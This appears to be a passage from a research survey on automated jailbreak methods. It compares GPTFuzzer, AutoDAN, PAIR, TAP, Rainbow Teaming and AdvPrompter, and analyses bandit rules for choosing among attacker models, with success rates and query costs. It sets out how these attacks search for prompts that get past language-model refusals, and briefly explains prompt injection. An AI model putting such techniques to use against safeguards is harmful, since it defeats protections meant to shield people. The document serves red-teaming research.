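GPTFuzzer already treats the choice of a seed as a bandit problem. One of its selection rules gives each template the score

r̄ + c · √( 2 ln N / (n + 1) )

and picks the highest. Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is how often the rule has picked it, N is the number of rounds and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 0.5 and N is 100. A template with an average reward of 0.5 after 40 picks scores 0.74, while one with an average of 0.2 after only 4 picks scores 0.88, so the rule tries the less familiar template next. This is a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which Red-Bandit also uses.

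Yu and colleagues found that UCB could get stuck on the descendants of one early success. Their preferred rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the templates in a tree, with each new template below the one it came from. The rule starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the highest-scoring child, but at each step it has a fixed probability of stopping early and using the template it has reached. The reward for a success also shrinks with depth in the tree, down to a minimum, which makes the search less likely to follow one line of descent for too long.

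With the same budget of 50,000 queries, the best template worked on 29% of the questions when seeds were taken in turn, 37% under random selection, 55% under UCB and 60% under MCTS-Explore. Yu and colleagues give no error estimates, so the five-point difference between UCB and MCTS-Explore could be due to chance, but both beat random selection by enough to suggest that selection matters.

GPTFuzzer and Red-Bandit both balance exploration and exploitation, but GPTFuzzer selects a text to rewrite, while Red-Bandit selects one of ten trained models. Trying each of the ten models once takes ten prompts, whereas trying each of 77 templates once on 100 questions takes 7,700 queries, about a sixth of GPTFuzzer's budget. However, GPTFuzzer adds each successful rewrite to its pool, so the pool can come to include an attack that nobody planned for. Red-Bandit cannot add a style during the test.

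A template is also a fixed text, which a developer can filter out or train against. Yu and colleagues give an example of a template that stopped working after a ChatGPT update, until they added some text to it. An expert generates a new prompt each time, so blocking one of its prompts achieves less, unless the expert has collapsed into repeating itself.

Training can also improve the search itself. *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024) trains an agent with reinforcement learning to guide the search, on the grounds that choosing mutation operators at random wastes queries.

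### Genetic search with token probabilities

GPTFuzzer learns nothing from a refusal except that the template failed. AutoDAN, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced, gets a graded score even then. Its score for a prompt is the log-probability that the target will open its reply with words of agreement:

S = Σ ln P( rₖ | prompt, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁ )

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of that opening. A prompt that makes agreement slightly more likely scores higher, although the target still refuses. To compute the score, the tester needs the target's token probabilities, so AutoDAN can't search directly against a model that returns only text.

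AutoDAN starts from one hand-written prompt, which a language model rewrites into a varied population. In each generation, the best prompts survive unchanged. The others become parents with a probability that rises with their score, and pairs of parents exchange sentences. A language model then rewrites some of the offspring. AutoDAN also searches at the level of words. It gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the high-scoring words.

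On the 520 AdvBench goals, AutoDAN succeeded about 98% of the time against two lightly protected models, Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B, and 61% of the time against Llama 2 7B chat. These figures count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Liu and colleagues report perplexity but no diversity score. On Llama 2, AutoDAN's perplexity was 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG, the gradient-based method of Zou and colleagues.

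A single goal took about 715 seconds on one A100 GPU, so the whole list would take about 103 hours. This estimate leaves out the work that went into the hand-written starting prompt. The prompt succeeded on only 2% of the goals by itself, but adding it to a basic version of the search raised success from 27% to 42%. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that ready-made prompts of this kind hide part of the computation an attack requires.

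### Refinement by an attacker model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which instructs a general-purpose model to write attacks for a given goal without using templates or probabilities. After each failure, the attacker receives its prompt, the target's reply and the judge's score, then explains how it could improve the prompt and writes a new one. The target receives only the newest prompt.

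Chao and colleagues run 30 such conversations in parallel, with at most three prompts in each, so PAIR uses at most 90 queries per goal. The budget therefore goes toward many fresh starts rather than long refinement. The conversations have different instructions, which suggest a logical appeal, an authority's endorsement, or role play.

On 100 goals from JailbreakBench, another public collection, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna 13B, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 7B chat and none against Claude 2. Chao and colleagues report an average of 23.7 queries per success on GPT-4, but that average excludes the 52 failed goals, each of which used all 90 allowed queries. Including the failures, PAIR used about 5,800 queries to get 48 successes, or about 121 per success.

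TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR with branching and pruning. In the version by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), the attacker writes four variations of each prompt instead of one, and an evaluator model removes those that have drifted from the goal before the target sees them. After the target replies, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and repeats the process, for up to ten rounds. If the evaluator removed nothing, this would take 340 queries: 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight.

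In practice TAP usually stops much sooner. On 50 AdvBench goals, it succeeded on 90% against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 39.6 queries for PAIR. Against Claude 3 Opus it succeeded on 60%, compared with 24% for PAIR, but averaged 116 queries to PAIR's 55. Against Llama 2 it succeeded on only 4%.

Branching and the check for drift both help. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded on 84% of the goals with 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated that version 40 times per goal. Without the check for drift, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. However, the check requires the evaluator to read every candidate, and the count of queries to the target doesn't include this work.

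### An archive of attacks

GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP search for prompts that work, and their original experiments include no diversity score. Rainbow Teaming is designed to find varied prompts as well. Its grid of risk categories and attack styles is based on MAP-Elites, an older quality-diversity method.

Samvelyan and colleagues rewrite a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. The mutator, a Llama 2 70B model, changes the risk category first and then the style, and the program drops the result if its wording is too close to the parent's. The search can turn a working prompt about fraud into one about hacking. Versions that started afresh each time, or that changed prompts only within their own cell, did worse.

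The check on wording makes the archive's prompts more varied but slightly less effective. With it, 92% of the prompts worked on Llama 2 7B chat and Self-BLEU was 0.42. Without it, 99% worked, but Self-BLEU rose to 0.79 because the search copied effective prompts into many cells. The choice of judge also matters. When Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama Guard's score to decide which prompt to keep, success rose by Llama Guard's count but fell by GPT-4's, because the search had optimized for the classifier's score.

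A run of 2,000 rounds, with 16 prompts in each batch, requires up to 32,000 replies from the target and four times as many judgements, and yields 100 prompts. These prompts are useful for fine-tuning the target to resist attacks. After Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on prompts from 12 archives, prompts from three other archives succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, a new search against the fine-tuned model still filled 39% of its archive with working attacks, so testing the model only on the old prompts would have overstated its safety.

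Ruby Teaming's memory lets the mutator draw on earlier successes when it writes the next prompt. *RainbowPlus* (2025) identifies two other limits of the original design: a cell holds only one prompt, and the judge can only compare prompts in pairs.

All five original studies tested Llama 2 7B chat:

| Method | Access to the target | Budget | Success on Llama 2 7B chat | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
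| GPTFuzzer | Replies only | 50,000 queries for 100 questions | 60% of questions, best template | None |
| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | About 12 minutes of GPU time per goal | 61% of goals | None |
| PAIR | Replies only | Up to 90 queries per goal | 4% of goals | None |
| TAP | Replies only | Up to 340 queries per goal | 4% of goals | None |
| Rainbow Teaming | Replies only | Up to 32,000 queries per archive | 92% of stored prompts | Self-BLEU 0.42 |

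The success rates cannot be used to rank the methods, because GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN start from attacks that people wrote, PAIR and TAP start without them, and Rainbow Teaming can choose any harmful request that fits a category. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested Rainbow Teaming on the 100 specific goals in JailbreakBench, where it succeeded on 41 according to Llama Guard and 7 according to JailbreakBench's own classifier. PAIR succeeded on 11 and 1, respectively, although it used the same model to write twice as many prompts.

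### What training and searching cost

Training an attacker in advance is worthwhile only if it saves enough work on later tests. *TROJail* (2025), which trains an attacker for multi-turn conversations, reports about 100 GPU-hours of training on four A100s. Each attack then took 6.54 queries across all the models involved, compared with 26.72 and 28.78 for two training-free methods.

Let F be the cost of training, k the number of attempts per goal and a the cost of an attempt, with t for the trained attacker and s for the search. The trained attacker becomes cheaper after

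n = F / ( kₛaₛ − kₜaₜ )

goals. Suppose, purely for illustration, that training costs $500. The trained attacker makes 10 attempts per goal at 1.1 cents each, which comes to $0.11. The search makes 40 attempts at 2 cents each, because it uses a larger model to write the prompts, which comes to $0.80. The trained attacker then breaks even after 725 goals. With the 200 standard HarmBench behaviours, that happens while the tester is examining the fourth target. If the tester had to train a new attacker for every target, training alone would cost $2.50 per goal and the search would always be cheaper.

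The comparison therefore depends on how much a trained attacker is reused. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning training can take 10,000 queries to the target, which costs over $100 for a model such as GPT-5, and warns that the resulting attackers often transfer poorly. In the example, another $100 would raise the break-even point to 870 goals. Red-Bandit avoids this expense because its experts train without a target, which is probably the best economic argument for its design.

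Ziakas and colleagues describe search and mutation methods as highly query-intensive. The description fits Rainbow Teaming but is less fair to TAP, which needed 16 queries per goal on GPT-4o. Their own method, Red-Bandit, uses up to 10 or 20 attempts.

Testers can also spread the cost of a search over many tests. They can put new questions into GPTFuzzer's templates without searching again. *AutoRISE* (2026) spent $115.85 on two searches for attack strategies, without any training, and could then test each further model for $1 to $3. *AgenticRed* (2026), which searches for whole red-teaming systems, gives a higher cost of $500 to $1,000 for a single run, most of it for GPU time.

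The formula also assumes that both methods find the same weaknesses. If the cheaper one misses some, the tester saves money but finds fewer weaknesses to repair.

### Search methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on the methods of 2023, mostly by changing the parts around the search loop. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) keeps GPTFuzzer's MCTS-Explore rule but replaces the judge with a score from neurons in the target that respond to unsafe requests. Computing this score requires the target's weights but not a full reply. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) runs a genetic search over combinations of strategies rather than wording, which is closer to choosing among attack styles.

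In both GPTFuzzer and *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a mixture of operators worked better than any single one. GPTFuzzer's best single operator, merging, produced a template that worked on 47% of the questions, compared with 60% for all five together. *ContextualJailbreak* suggests that mixing helps because some of its operators improve poor prompts, while another mainly turns near-successes into successes. A rule that always chose the operator with the most final successes could therefore neglect the operators that improve poor prompts enough for later success.

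The old methods also remain effective against some newer models. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), PAIR broke most of the tested defences in its first round, and it needed fewer rounds against GPT-4.1 than an attack that changed only the end of the prompt. This is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model.

Training and refinement can be combined. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker that can query the target repeatedly and revise its prompt before submitting it. For the same number of queries, revising in sequence succeeded more often than making independent attempts, especially when many queries were allowed. Red-Bandit uses the target's replies only to choose the next expert, so it may lose some of this benefit.

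### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair comparison would give every method the same total budget, including training. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with its original settings and finds that PAIR has a high success rate but uses far more tokens per query than several competitors. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) limits PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo to the same number of target queries. But AutoDAN-Turbo, a later method that collects strategies in a library, had built up 55 strategies from 150 other requests before the evaluation began.

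Counting only target queries also favours methods that do most of their computation outside the target model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts computation instead. It adds 2NL operations per step to PAIR's total, where N is the number of weights in the attacker and L is the number of tokens it processes. An attacker with 7 billion weights that processes 1,000 tokens adds 14 trillion operations, which a count of target queries would leave out.

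The closest comparisons of trained attackers with search concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the target reads. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with 15,000 queries and used 32,000 in total, including training, over 1,700 test cases. PAIR needed 2.3 times that total and TAP 2.6 times, and both succeeded less often. By these figures, PAIR used about 43 queries per case and the trained attacker about 10 after training, so the trained attacker's total, including training, falls below PAIR's after roughly 450 cases. This comparison counts only queries, not the computation for updating the attacker's weights.

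*AutoPI* (2026) reports the opposite result, also for prompt injection. Its training-free search uses about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, while a trained competitor uses 1.8, or at least 4.7 with training included. When a trained attacker uses more GPU time per attempt even before training is counted, reusing it can't make its total lower unless it also needs fewer attempts per success. The two results are compatible because one is measured in queries and the other in processor time, but they show that which method is more efficient can depend on the unit.

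*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) provides better accounting by listing the target runs that each method uses before and during the test. It gives several methods, including one that mutates prompts by tree search, the same 2,880 runs before the test. None of these studies provides comparable accounting for jailbreak attackers that covers the full costs of training, prompt-writing, target replies and judging. The claim that trained attackers are cheaper than search therefore holds only for particular prices and amounts of reuse.

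## What bandit theory guarantees, and for which objective

Bandit theory provides rules for choosing among experts such as Red-Bandit's and proofs of how well these rules work. The proofs concern the total number of successful attempts, whereas ASR@10 counts the goals on which at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

### Experts as arms

In each round t, the rule picks one of K experts, the expert writes a prompt, and the judge turns the target's reply into a reward Xₜ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The rule learns only from these verdicts, so it also learns from the judge's mistakes. Expert i has a fixed but unknown success rate μᵢ. Let μ* be the highest of these rates and Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ the gap between expert i and the best one. The expected regret after T rounds is

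R(T) = Tμ* − E[ Σ Xₜ ] = Σ Δᵢ · E[ nᵢ(T) ]

where nᵢ(T) is how often the rule has picked expert i. Each use of a weaker expert therefore costs, on average, that expert's gap.

In the earlier example of one expert with a success rate of 50% and nine with 5%, random choice has a regret of 40.5 after 100 rounds. Its regret grows in proportion to T because it ignores the results of earlier rounds. If a rule's regret grows more slowly than T, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

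### How the rules choose

The simplest rule is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it picks the expert with the highest average reward so far, and with probability ε it picks one at random. It then updates the average of the expert it used:

r̄ᵢ ← r̄ᵢ + (Xₜ − r̄ᵢ) / nᵢ

Ziakas and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the rule keeps exploring at the same rate even after it has found the best expert. In the example, this loses about 4 successes per 100 attempts. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that a constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to T. They prove that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks as min(1, cK/(d²t)), but the tester then has to know d, a lower bound on the gap between the best expert and the next. In the example, with d at 0.45 and c at 5, which is roughly the value of c where their bound becomes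 useful, the rule would choose at random for the first 247 rounds.

The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, works for experts much as it does for GPTFuzzer's templates. It tries every expert once, and from then on picks the one with the highest score

r̄ᵢ + c · √( ln t / nᵢ )

where t is the number of rounds so far. An expert's bonus shrinks each time the rule uses it and rises slowly while the rule uses others. Ziakas and colleagues set c to √2, which gives UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed.

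Suppose 20 rounds have passed. An expert with 3 successes in 4 tries has an average of 0.75 and a bonus of 1.22, so it scores about 1.97. An expert that failed in its only try has an average of 0 and a bonus of 2.45, so it scores about 2.45. UCB therefore picks the second expert, because a single failure is weak evidence that it is bad.

Thompson sampling explores by drawing random numbers that reflect how uncertain each success rate is. According to *Thompson Sampling* (2012), the rule dates from a 1933 paper on allocating medical treatments. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, set out the version for rewards of 0 and 1:

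1. For each expert, count its successes S and its failures F, both starting at 0.
2. Draw a number for each expert from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1).
3. Use the expert with the highest number.
4. Add 1 to that expert's S or F, depending on the result.

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each success rate is given the results so far. With no results it is flat between 0 and 1, and it narrows as results come in. In the UCB example, the distributions are Beta(4, 2) for the expert with 3 successes in 4 tries and Beta(1, 2) for the one that failed its only try. The number drawn for the second expert is higher with probability 1/7, so if these were the only two experts, Thompson sampling would usually choose the first, whereas UCB would certainly choose the second.

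Thompson sampling's randomness also helps when a tester sends many prompts at once. UCB's scores don't change until results arrive, so it would use the same expert for the whole batch, while Thompson sampling draws new random values for each prompt and can choose different experts. Agrawal and Goyal cite experiments in which Thompson sampling performed better than other methods when feedback was delayed or batched.

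EXP3 works even if success rates change from round to round. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, give every expert a weight wᵢ, which starts at 1. The rule picks expert i with probability

pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ / Σ wⱼ + γ / K

and then multiplies the weight of the expert it used by

exp( γXₜ / (K pᵢ) )

The parameter γ sets how often the rule explores at random. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for having fewer results from experts the rule rarely picks. With ten experts and γ at 0.1, a success in the first round raises an expert's probability from 10% to only 10.8%, so EXP3 reacts slowly to any single result.

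### Ten experts and ten attempts

Ten attempts per goal are only enough to try each expert once, so UCB has to carry its counts over from one goal to the next. With 104 AdvBench goals, it gets up to 1,040 rounds.

Even then, UCB1 concentrates slowly. One can estimate how it divides its attempts by setting each expert's average to its true success rate and finding the counts at which all the scores are equal. In the example with one good expert and nine weak ones, UCB1 would use the good expert in about 25 of the first 100 rounds and about 650 of the first 1,000. Its overall success rate would be about 16% after 100 rounds and 34% after 1,000, compared with 50% for the good expert alone. The gap of 45 percentage points between the good and weak experts is unusually large, and a smaller gap would slow UCB1 further. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) reports this slowness in practice,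 where its UCB rule spread its choices almost evenly over categories of harmful request.

A smaller exploration bonus makes the rule concentrate on one expert sooner, but raises the risk that it settles on the wrong one. Auer and colleagues tested UCB1-Tuned, a variant of UCB1 that scales the bonus by an estimate of how much an expert's rewards vary. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, although they could not prove a regret bound for it. In the 20-round example, UCB1-Tuned would score the two experts 1.18 and 0.87 and pick the successful one. Auer and colleagues ran their experiments for 100,000 rounds, about a hundred times as many as a test on 104 goals allows, so the results are weak evidence of which rule is best for red-teaming.

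### What the theorems say about a short test

The table gives proven upper bounds on expected regret. The sums run over the weaker experts, and d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how easy it is to tell a success rate of p from one of q using data.

| Rule | Upper limit on regret after T rounds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, shrinking ε | Proportional to ln T | Fixed success rates and a known lower bound on the smallest gap |
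| UCB1 | 8 · Σ (ln T / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δᵢ | Fixed success rates |
| Thompson sampling | (1 + η) · Σ (Δᵢ ln T / d(μᵢ, μ*)) + a constant that depends on η, for small η > 0 | Fixed success rates and rewards of 0 or 1 |
| EXP3 | 2.63 · √(gK ln K) | Any rewards between 0 and 1, and a known upper limit g on the best expert's total |

Logarithmic growth is slow, but the constants are large for a test of this size. In the example, the UCB1 limit after 1,040 rounds is a loss of about 1,129 successes, which is more than the 520 the best expert would have, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The limit falls below the regret of random choice only after about 3,200 rounds.

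A tester who knows only the number of rounds can set EXP3's g to 1,040, which limits the loss to 407 successes. This guarantees at least 113 successes on average, slightly more than the 99 from random choice. EXP3's limit is the more informative of the two in this example, even though it grows faster, with the square root of T.

These limits cover the worst case, and the rules normally do better. The estimate above implies that UCB1 would lose about 158 successes in 1,000 rounds, far fewer than its proven limit. The theorems therefore give good reason to expect learning in a long campaign, but they cannot show that a rule has learned much in a short benchmark. Ziakas and colleagues argue that Red-Bandit does better once the budget allows enough exploration according to such bounds, but they do not calculate the bounds for their experiments. They acknowledge that the rule may not settle on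 the best expert when the budget is tight.

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, in the long run, a rule that performs well on every problem must use each weaker expert at least about ln T / d(μᵢ, μ*) times. For 1,040 rounds and success rates of 5% and 50%, this is about 14 uses. For rates of 40% and 50%, it is about 345, because many more results are needed to tell the experts apart. But choosing the 40% expert over the 50% one loses only 0.1 expected successes per attempt, so a rule can have low regret without knowing which of two good experts is better.

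Agrawal and Goyal prove that Thompson sampling matches this limit to within any small factor, and that its regret is at most proportional to √(KT ln T) however small the gaps are. No rule can improve much on this second bound, since for every T some set of K success rates makes any rule's regret at least proportional to √(KT), as Auer and colleagues show in their work on EXP3.

### Choosing by goal

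The rules so far look for the one expert that is best on average. A contextual bandit also uses a description of the current goal, such as a category or an embedding, so it can learn, for example, to use technical terms for cybersecurity goals and role play for fraud. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rules for choosing among 70 known jailbreak methods, with embeddings of the requests as context.

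Using context raises the success rate that a selection rule can achieve, but it also gives the rule more to learn. The EXP3 work bounds regret against the best of N strategies by a quantity proportional to √(KT ln N). With six categories of goal and ten experts, there are a million ways to assign an expert to each category. Since ln 1,000,000 is six times ln 10, the bound is about 2.4 times as large as for ten fixed choices. With 104 goals, each category would have about 17, so context would have to make a large difference to be worth the extra exploration.

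### Finding failures and diagnosing a weakness

Low regret is a sensible aim when every successful attempt is useful, as when a tester collects a model's failures to train on. A tester who wants to know which attack style a target handles worst has a different problem, best-arm identification, in which the tester spends a budget of n attempts and then names an expert J. The aim is to minimize the simple regret, μ* − μ_J, and failed attempts matter only because they use up the budget.

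Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prove that the lower a rule's guaranteed cumulative regret, the higher its simple regret must be in the worst case. A rule with low cumulative regret soon stops testing experts that look weak, so it rarely discovers that it has misjudged one. Expected simple regret falls exponentially with n when all experts get equal numbers of attempts, but it can fall no faster than a power of n with UCB. These rates describe long tests. When n is small or moderate, the paper also finds that UCB-type rules can recommend better arms than equal allocation does.

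Some rules are designed for identification. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which divides the budget into K − 1 phases and drops the weakest remaining arm after each. Its simple regret is of order

exp( −c n / (H ln K) ), where H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²

and c is a constant. H measures how hard it is to find the best arm. In the example, H is about 44. If the nine weaker experts succeeded 40% of the time instead of 5%, H would be 900, and the tester would need about twenty times as many attempts for the same reliability.

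Ziakas and colleagues also use Red-Bandit for diagnosis, inferring a target's weaknesses from how often the rule picks each style. These frequencies are a poor substitute for measured success rates, because the rule may pick a style rarely either because it works badly or because it failed in its first few tries. Three failures in three tries are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 63%. Dividing 1,040 attempts equally among ten styles would give each style 104, and the standard error for a success rate near 50% would be about 5 percentage points. For diagnosis, I would therefore prefer equal allocation or Successive Rejects, and would report success rates with their uncertainty.

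A tester can also do the two tasks in sequence. Horal and colleagues tried their attack strategies equally often for 200 interactions, then used a rule to choose among them for the next 200. Shukla and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the first, they learn on one set of goals and then freeze the rule, which they liken to best-arm identification. In the second, they continue learning on the new goals, which is ordinary regret minimisation. In both settings, they make one attempt per goal and carry the results over, so learning on 1,000 goals takes 1,000 queries, whereas trying each of 100 methods on every goal would take 100,000.

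### At least one success per goal

ASR@k counts goals, so a second success on the same goal adds nothing. The best single expert can therefore differ from the best set of experts. The derivation below relies only on the definitions of the two measures, not on a published experiment.

Suppose there are 100 goals. Expert A always succeeds on 60 of them and always fails on the rest. Expert B always succeeds on 50, of which 30 are goals where A fails. With two attempts per goal, the results are:

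| Experts used on each goal | Successful attempts out of 200 | Goals with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| A twice | 120 | 60 |
| B twice | 100 | 50 |
| A and B once each | 110 | 90 |

Always using A maximises cumulative reward and has zero regret, so it fully meets the objective of bandit theory, but it misses 30 goals that B could reach. Using both experts produces ten fewer successful attempts but raises ASR@2 from 60% to 90%.

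The conflict disappears if success is purely a matter of chance. If A succeeds with probability 0.6 on any attempt at any goal, and B with probability 0.5, then two attempts by A reach 84% of the goals on average, and one attempt by each reaches 80%, so the best single expert is also the best choice for ASR@2. Finding out where real experts fall between these cases would require results for every expert on every goal, including repeated attempts.

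*Best-of-K Bandits* (Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht, 2016) studies the general problem of choosing a set of k arms to maximise the chance that at least one succeeds. In one of its examples, the first arm succeeds half the time, the second succeeds exactly when the first fails, and every other arm succeeds three times out of four. The first two arms have the lowest averages, but together they never fail, whereas any two of the others both fail in one round out of sixteen on average. A rule that compares averages would therefore discard the best pair. In the worst case, a rule has to examine essentially every set, and there are 120 ways to choose three experts out of ten. If the arms succeed independently, the best set is the k arms with the highest success rates.

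A greedy rule avoids examining every set. It starts with the expert that succeeds on the most goals, and for each further attempt it picks

argmaxᵢ P( expert i succeeds | all earlier attempts at this goal failed )

In the example, the first greedy choice is A. On the 40 goals where A always fails, B succeeds 75% of the time, so B comes next. If the tester knows these probabilities, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage of goals.

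Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims, in *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits*, also give a way to learn greedy selection from experience. They address the same objective in web search, where the list should contain at least one document the user finds relevant. In red-teaming, their approach would use a separate bandit for each attempt, so the second bandit would learn which expert succeeds after the first attempt fails. This suits ASR@k better than a single shared bandit does, but it needs more data. If the first five attempts succeed on 80% of 104 goals, the sixth bandit has only 21 goals on which to compare ten experts.

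With ten experts and ten attempts, an even simpler option is rotation, which uses each expert once. If every expert always succeeds or always fails on a given goal, rotation reaches every goal that any expert can reach, and no selection rule can have a higher ASR@10. A selection rule could still save queries by finding a success sooner, but it can raise ASR@10 above rotation's only if a good expert succeeds on a repeated attempt after its first one failed. Rotation is therefore an essential baseline for any claim that a bandit improves ASR@10.

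A tester may also want as many distinct failures as possible rather than one per goal. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, designed a rule called Good-UCB for problems of this kind. It estimates how likely each expert is to find something new from the number of items that have turned up exactly once, Uᵢ, and picks the expert with the highest value of

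Uᵢ / nᵢ + C · √( ln(4t) / nᵢ )

If an expert has found 12 kinds of failure exactly once each in 40 attempts, its estimated chance of finding a new kind on its next attempt is 30%. An expert that keeps finding the same few failures gets a low estimate even if every attempt succeeds. To use this estimate, a tester would need a way to decide whether two failures are the same kind, such as the grid of risk categories and styles in Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming.

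The proofs for Good-UCB assume that no two experts can find the same item, which is unlikely to hold for attack styles. When experts overlap, picking the one with the best immediate chance can be a mistake even with perfect information. In a two-attempt example from Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, this rule finds 1.40 items on average and a better plan finds 1.44. The loss is small, and the rule did well in their simulations with overlapping experts.

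### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee for UCB1 requires only that the expected reward from expert i's next attempt is μᵢ, whatever has happened so far. Experts need not succeed independently of one another. The requirement is approximately met if the tester makes one attempt per goal and takes the goals in random order. It is not met when the tester repeats attempts at the same goal, because a failure suggests that the goal is difficult. In the example, A's chance of success is 60% on a random goal but zero on a goal where it has just failed. The standard theorem therefore fits ASR@1 much better than ASR@10.

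Stopping after the first success distorts the averages further. If A always goes first and B gets only the 40 goals where A failed, B succeeds in 30 of 40 attempts. Its 75% average then looks better than A's 60%, although A succeeds on more goals. A rule that pools the results could switch to B for the wrong reason. Recording the number of earlier failures on each goal, as the separate bandits do, avoids this problem.

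A developer may also update the target during testing. Suppose an expert has succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts when an update blocks it completely. Its average falls to 50% only after 30 more failures, so a rule based on averages may keep using it for some time. EXP3 does not assume fixed success rates, but its basic guarantee compares it with the best single expert over the whole test, which may be a weak standard if the best expert has changed. The work on EXP3 also bounds the shortfall against a sequence of experts that changes a limited number of times. This bound is proportional to √(SKT ln(KT)), where S is roughly the number of changes, and the tester has to set an upper limit on S in advance. If the tester knows when the update happened, resetting the counts is simpler.

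Finally, regret weights every attempt equally, whatever it costs. This is reasonable for Red-Bandit's experts, which share a base model and have adapters of the same size. But Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the rule could also choose among whole red-teaming methods and even human testers, whose costs differ greatly. Suppose a person succeeds in 60% of attempts at $1.50 each, and an expert model succeeds in 10% at one cent each. A standard bandit would learn to use the person every time, even though each success would cost $2.50 instead of 10 cents.

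Dividing the success rate by the cost would correct this if every success were equally useful. But to cover more goals, the tester needs the chance of reaching a new goal per dollar. *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (Streeter and Golovin, 2008) solves a closely related problem with an algorithm that learns how to divide computing time among programs to finish as many jobs as possible before a deadline. With attackers as the programs and goals as the jobs, the algorithm would use an expensive attacker only when it was likely to succeed on goals that the cheap ones had missed.

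## Benchmark comparisons of selected experts with other attackers

Ziakas and colleagues first tested Red-Bandit on AdvBench, in October 2025. The version published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 adds HarmBench results. On AdvBench, Red-Bandit usually does worse than the best single trained attacker when each goal gets one attempt, but does better when each goal gets ten.

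### One round of a test

Each attempt at a goal has five steps:

1. The selection rule picks an expert on the basis of its results so far.
2. The expert receives the goal and the name of its style, and writes one prompt of at most 256 tokens.
3. The target receives the prompt and returns a text reply.
4. Llama Guard-1B, a smaller version of the classifier used in training, labels the reply unsafe (reward 1) or safe (reward 0).
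5. The rule updates that expert's count and average reward.

The experts' weights stay fixed throughout, so the only things that change during a test are ten counts and ten averages.

The rule is learned from Llama Guard's judgments, but the reported results use keyword matching to judge success on AdvBench and HarmBench's classifier on HarmBench. On AdvBench, a harmless reply that contains no refusal phrase therefore counts as a success in the results, while the rule records a failure. Ziakas and colleagues consider the separate judges an advantage, because an attacker that had only learned to exploit Llama Guard would do badly under an independent judge. This argument is reasonable for HarmBench's classifier but weaker for keyword matching.

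Ziakas and colleagues do not say whether UCB keeps its record from one goal to the next, and they link to no code, but their results make sense only if it does. If UCB started afresh on each goal, every style would get 10% of the attempts. Instead, historical scenarios got 34.7% of its attempts against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6.1% against Llama 3.1 8B. UCB also slightly outperformed random choice with one attempt per goal, which it could have done only by luck if it kept no record between goals.

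Because the record persists, the result on one goal depends on which goals came before it. The same test in a different order could give a different success rate.

### Two attackers trained as single models

The main competitors, AdvPrompter and Atoxia, each consist of one trained model. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, trained Llama 2 7B to write a suffix, a short continuation that goes after the goal. Training alternates between searching for good suffixes and fine-tuning the attacker on what the search found. The search looks for a suffix q that minimises

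L = −Σₜ (1/t) · ln P_target( rₜ | goal, q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁ ) − λ · Σₛ ln P_base( qₛ | goal, q₁, …, qₛ₋₁ )

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the words of an agreeing reply. The factor 1/t gives the most weight to the first words, since a target that has begun to agree tends to continue. The second term penalises suffixes that an ordinary language model finds improbable, which keeps them readable. Paulus and colleagues also tried standard reinforcement learning, but it did not produce an effective attacker.

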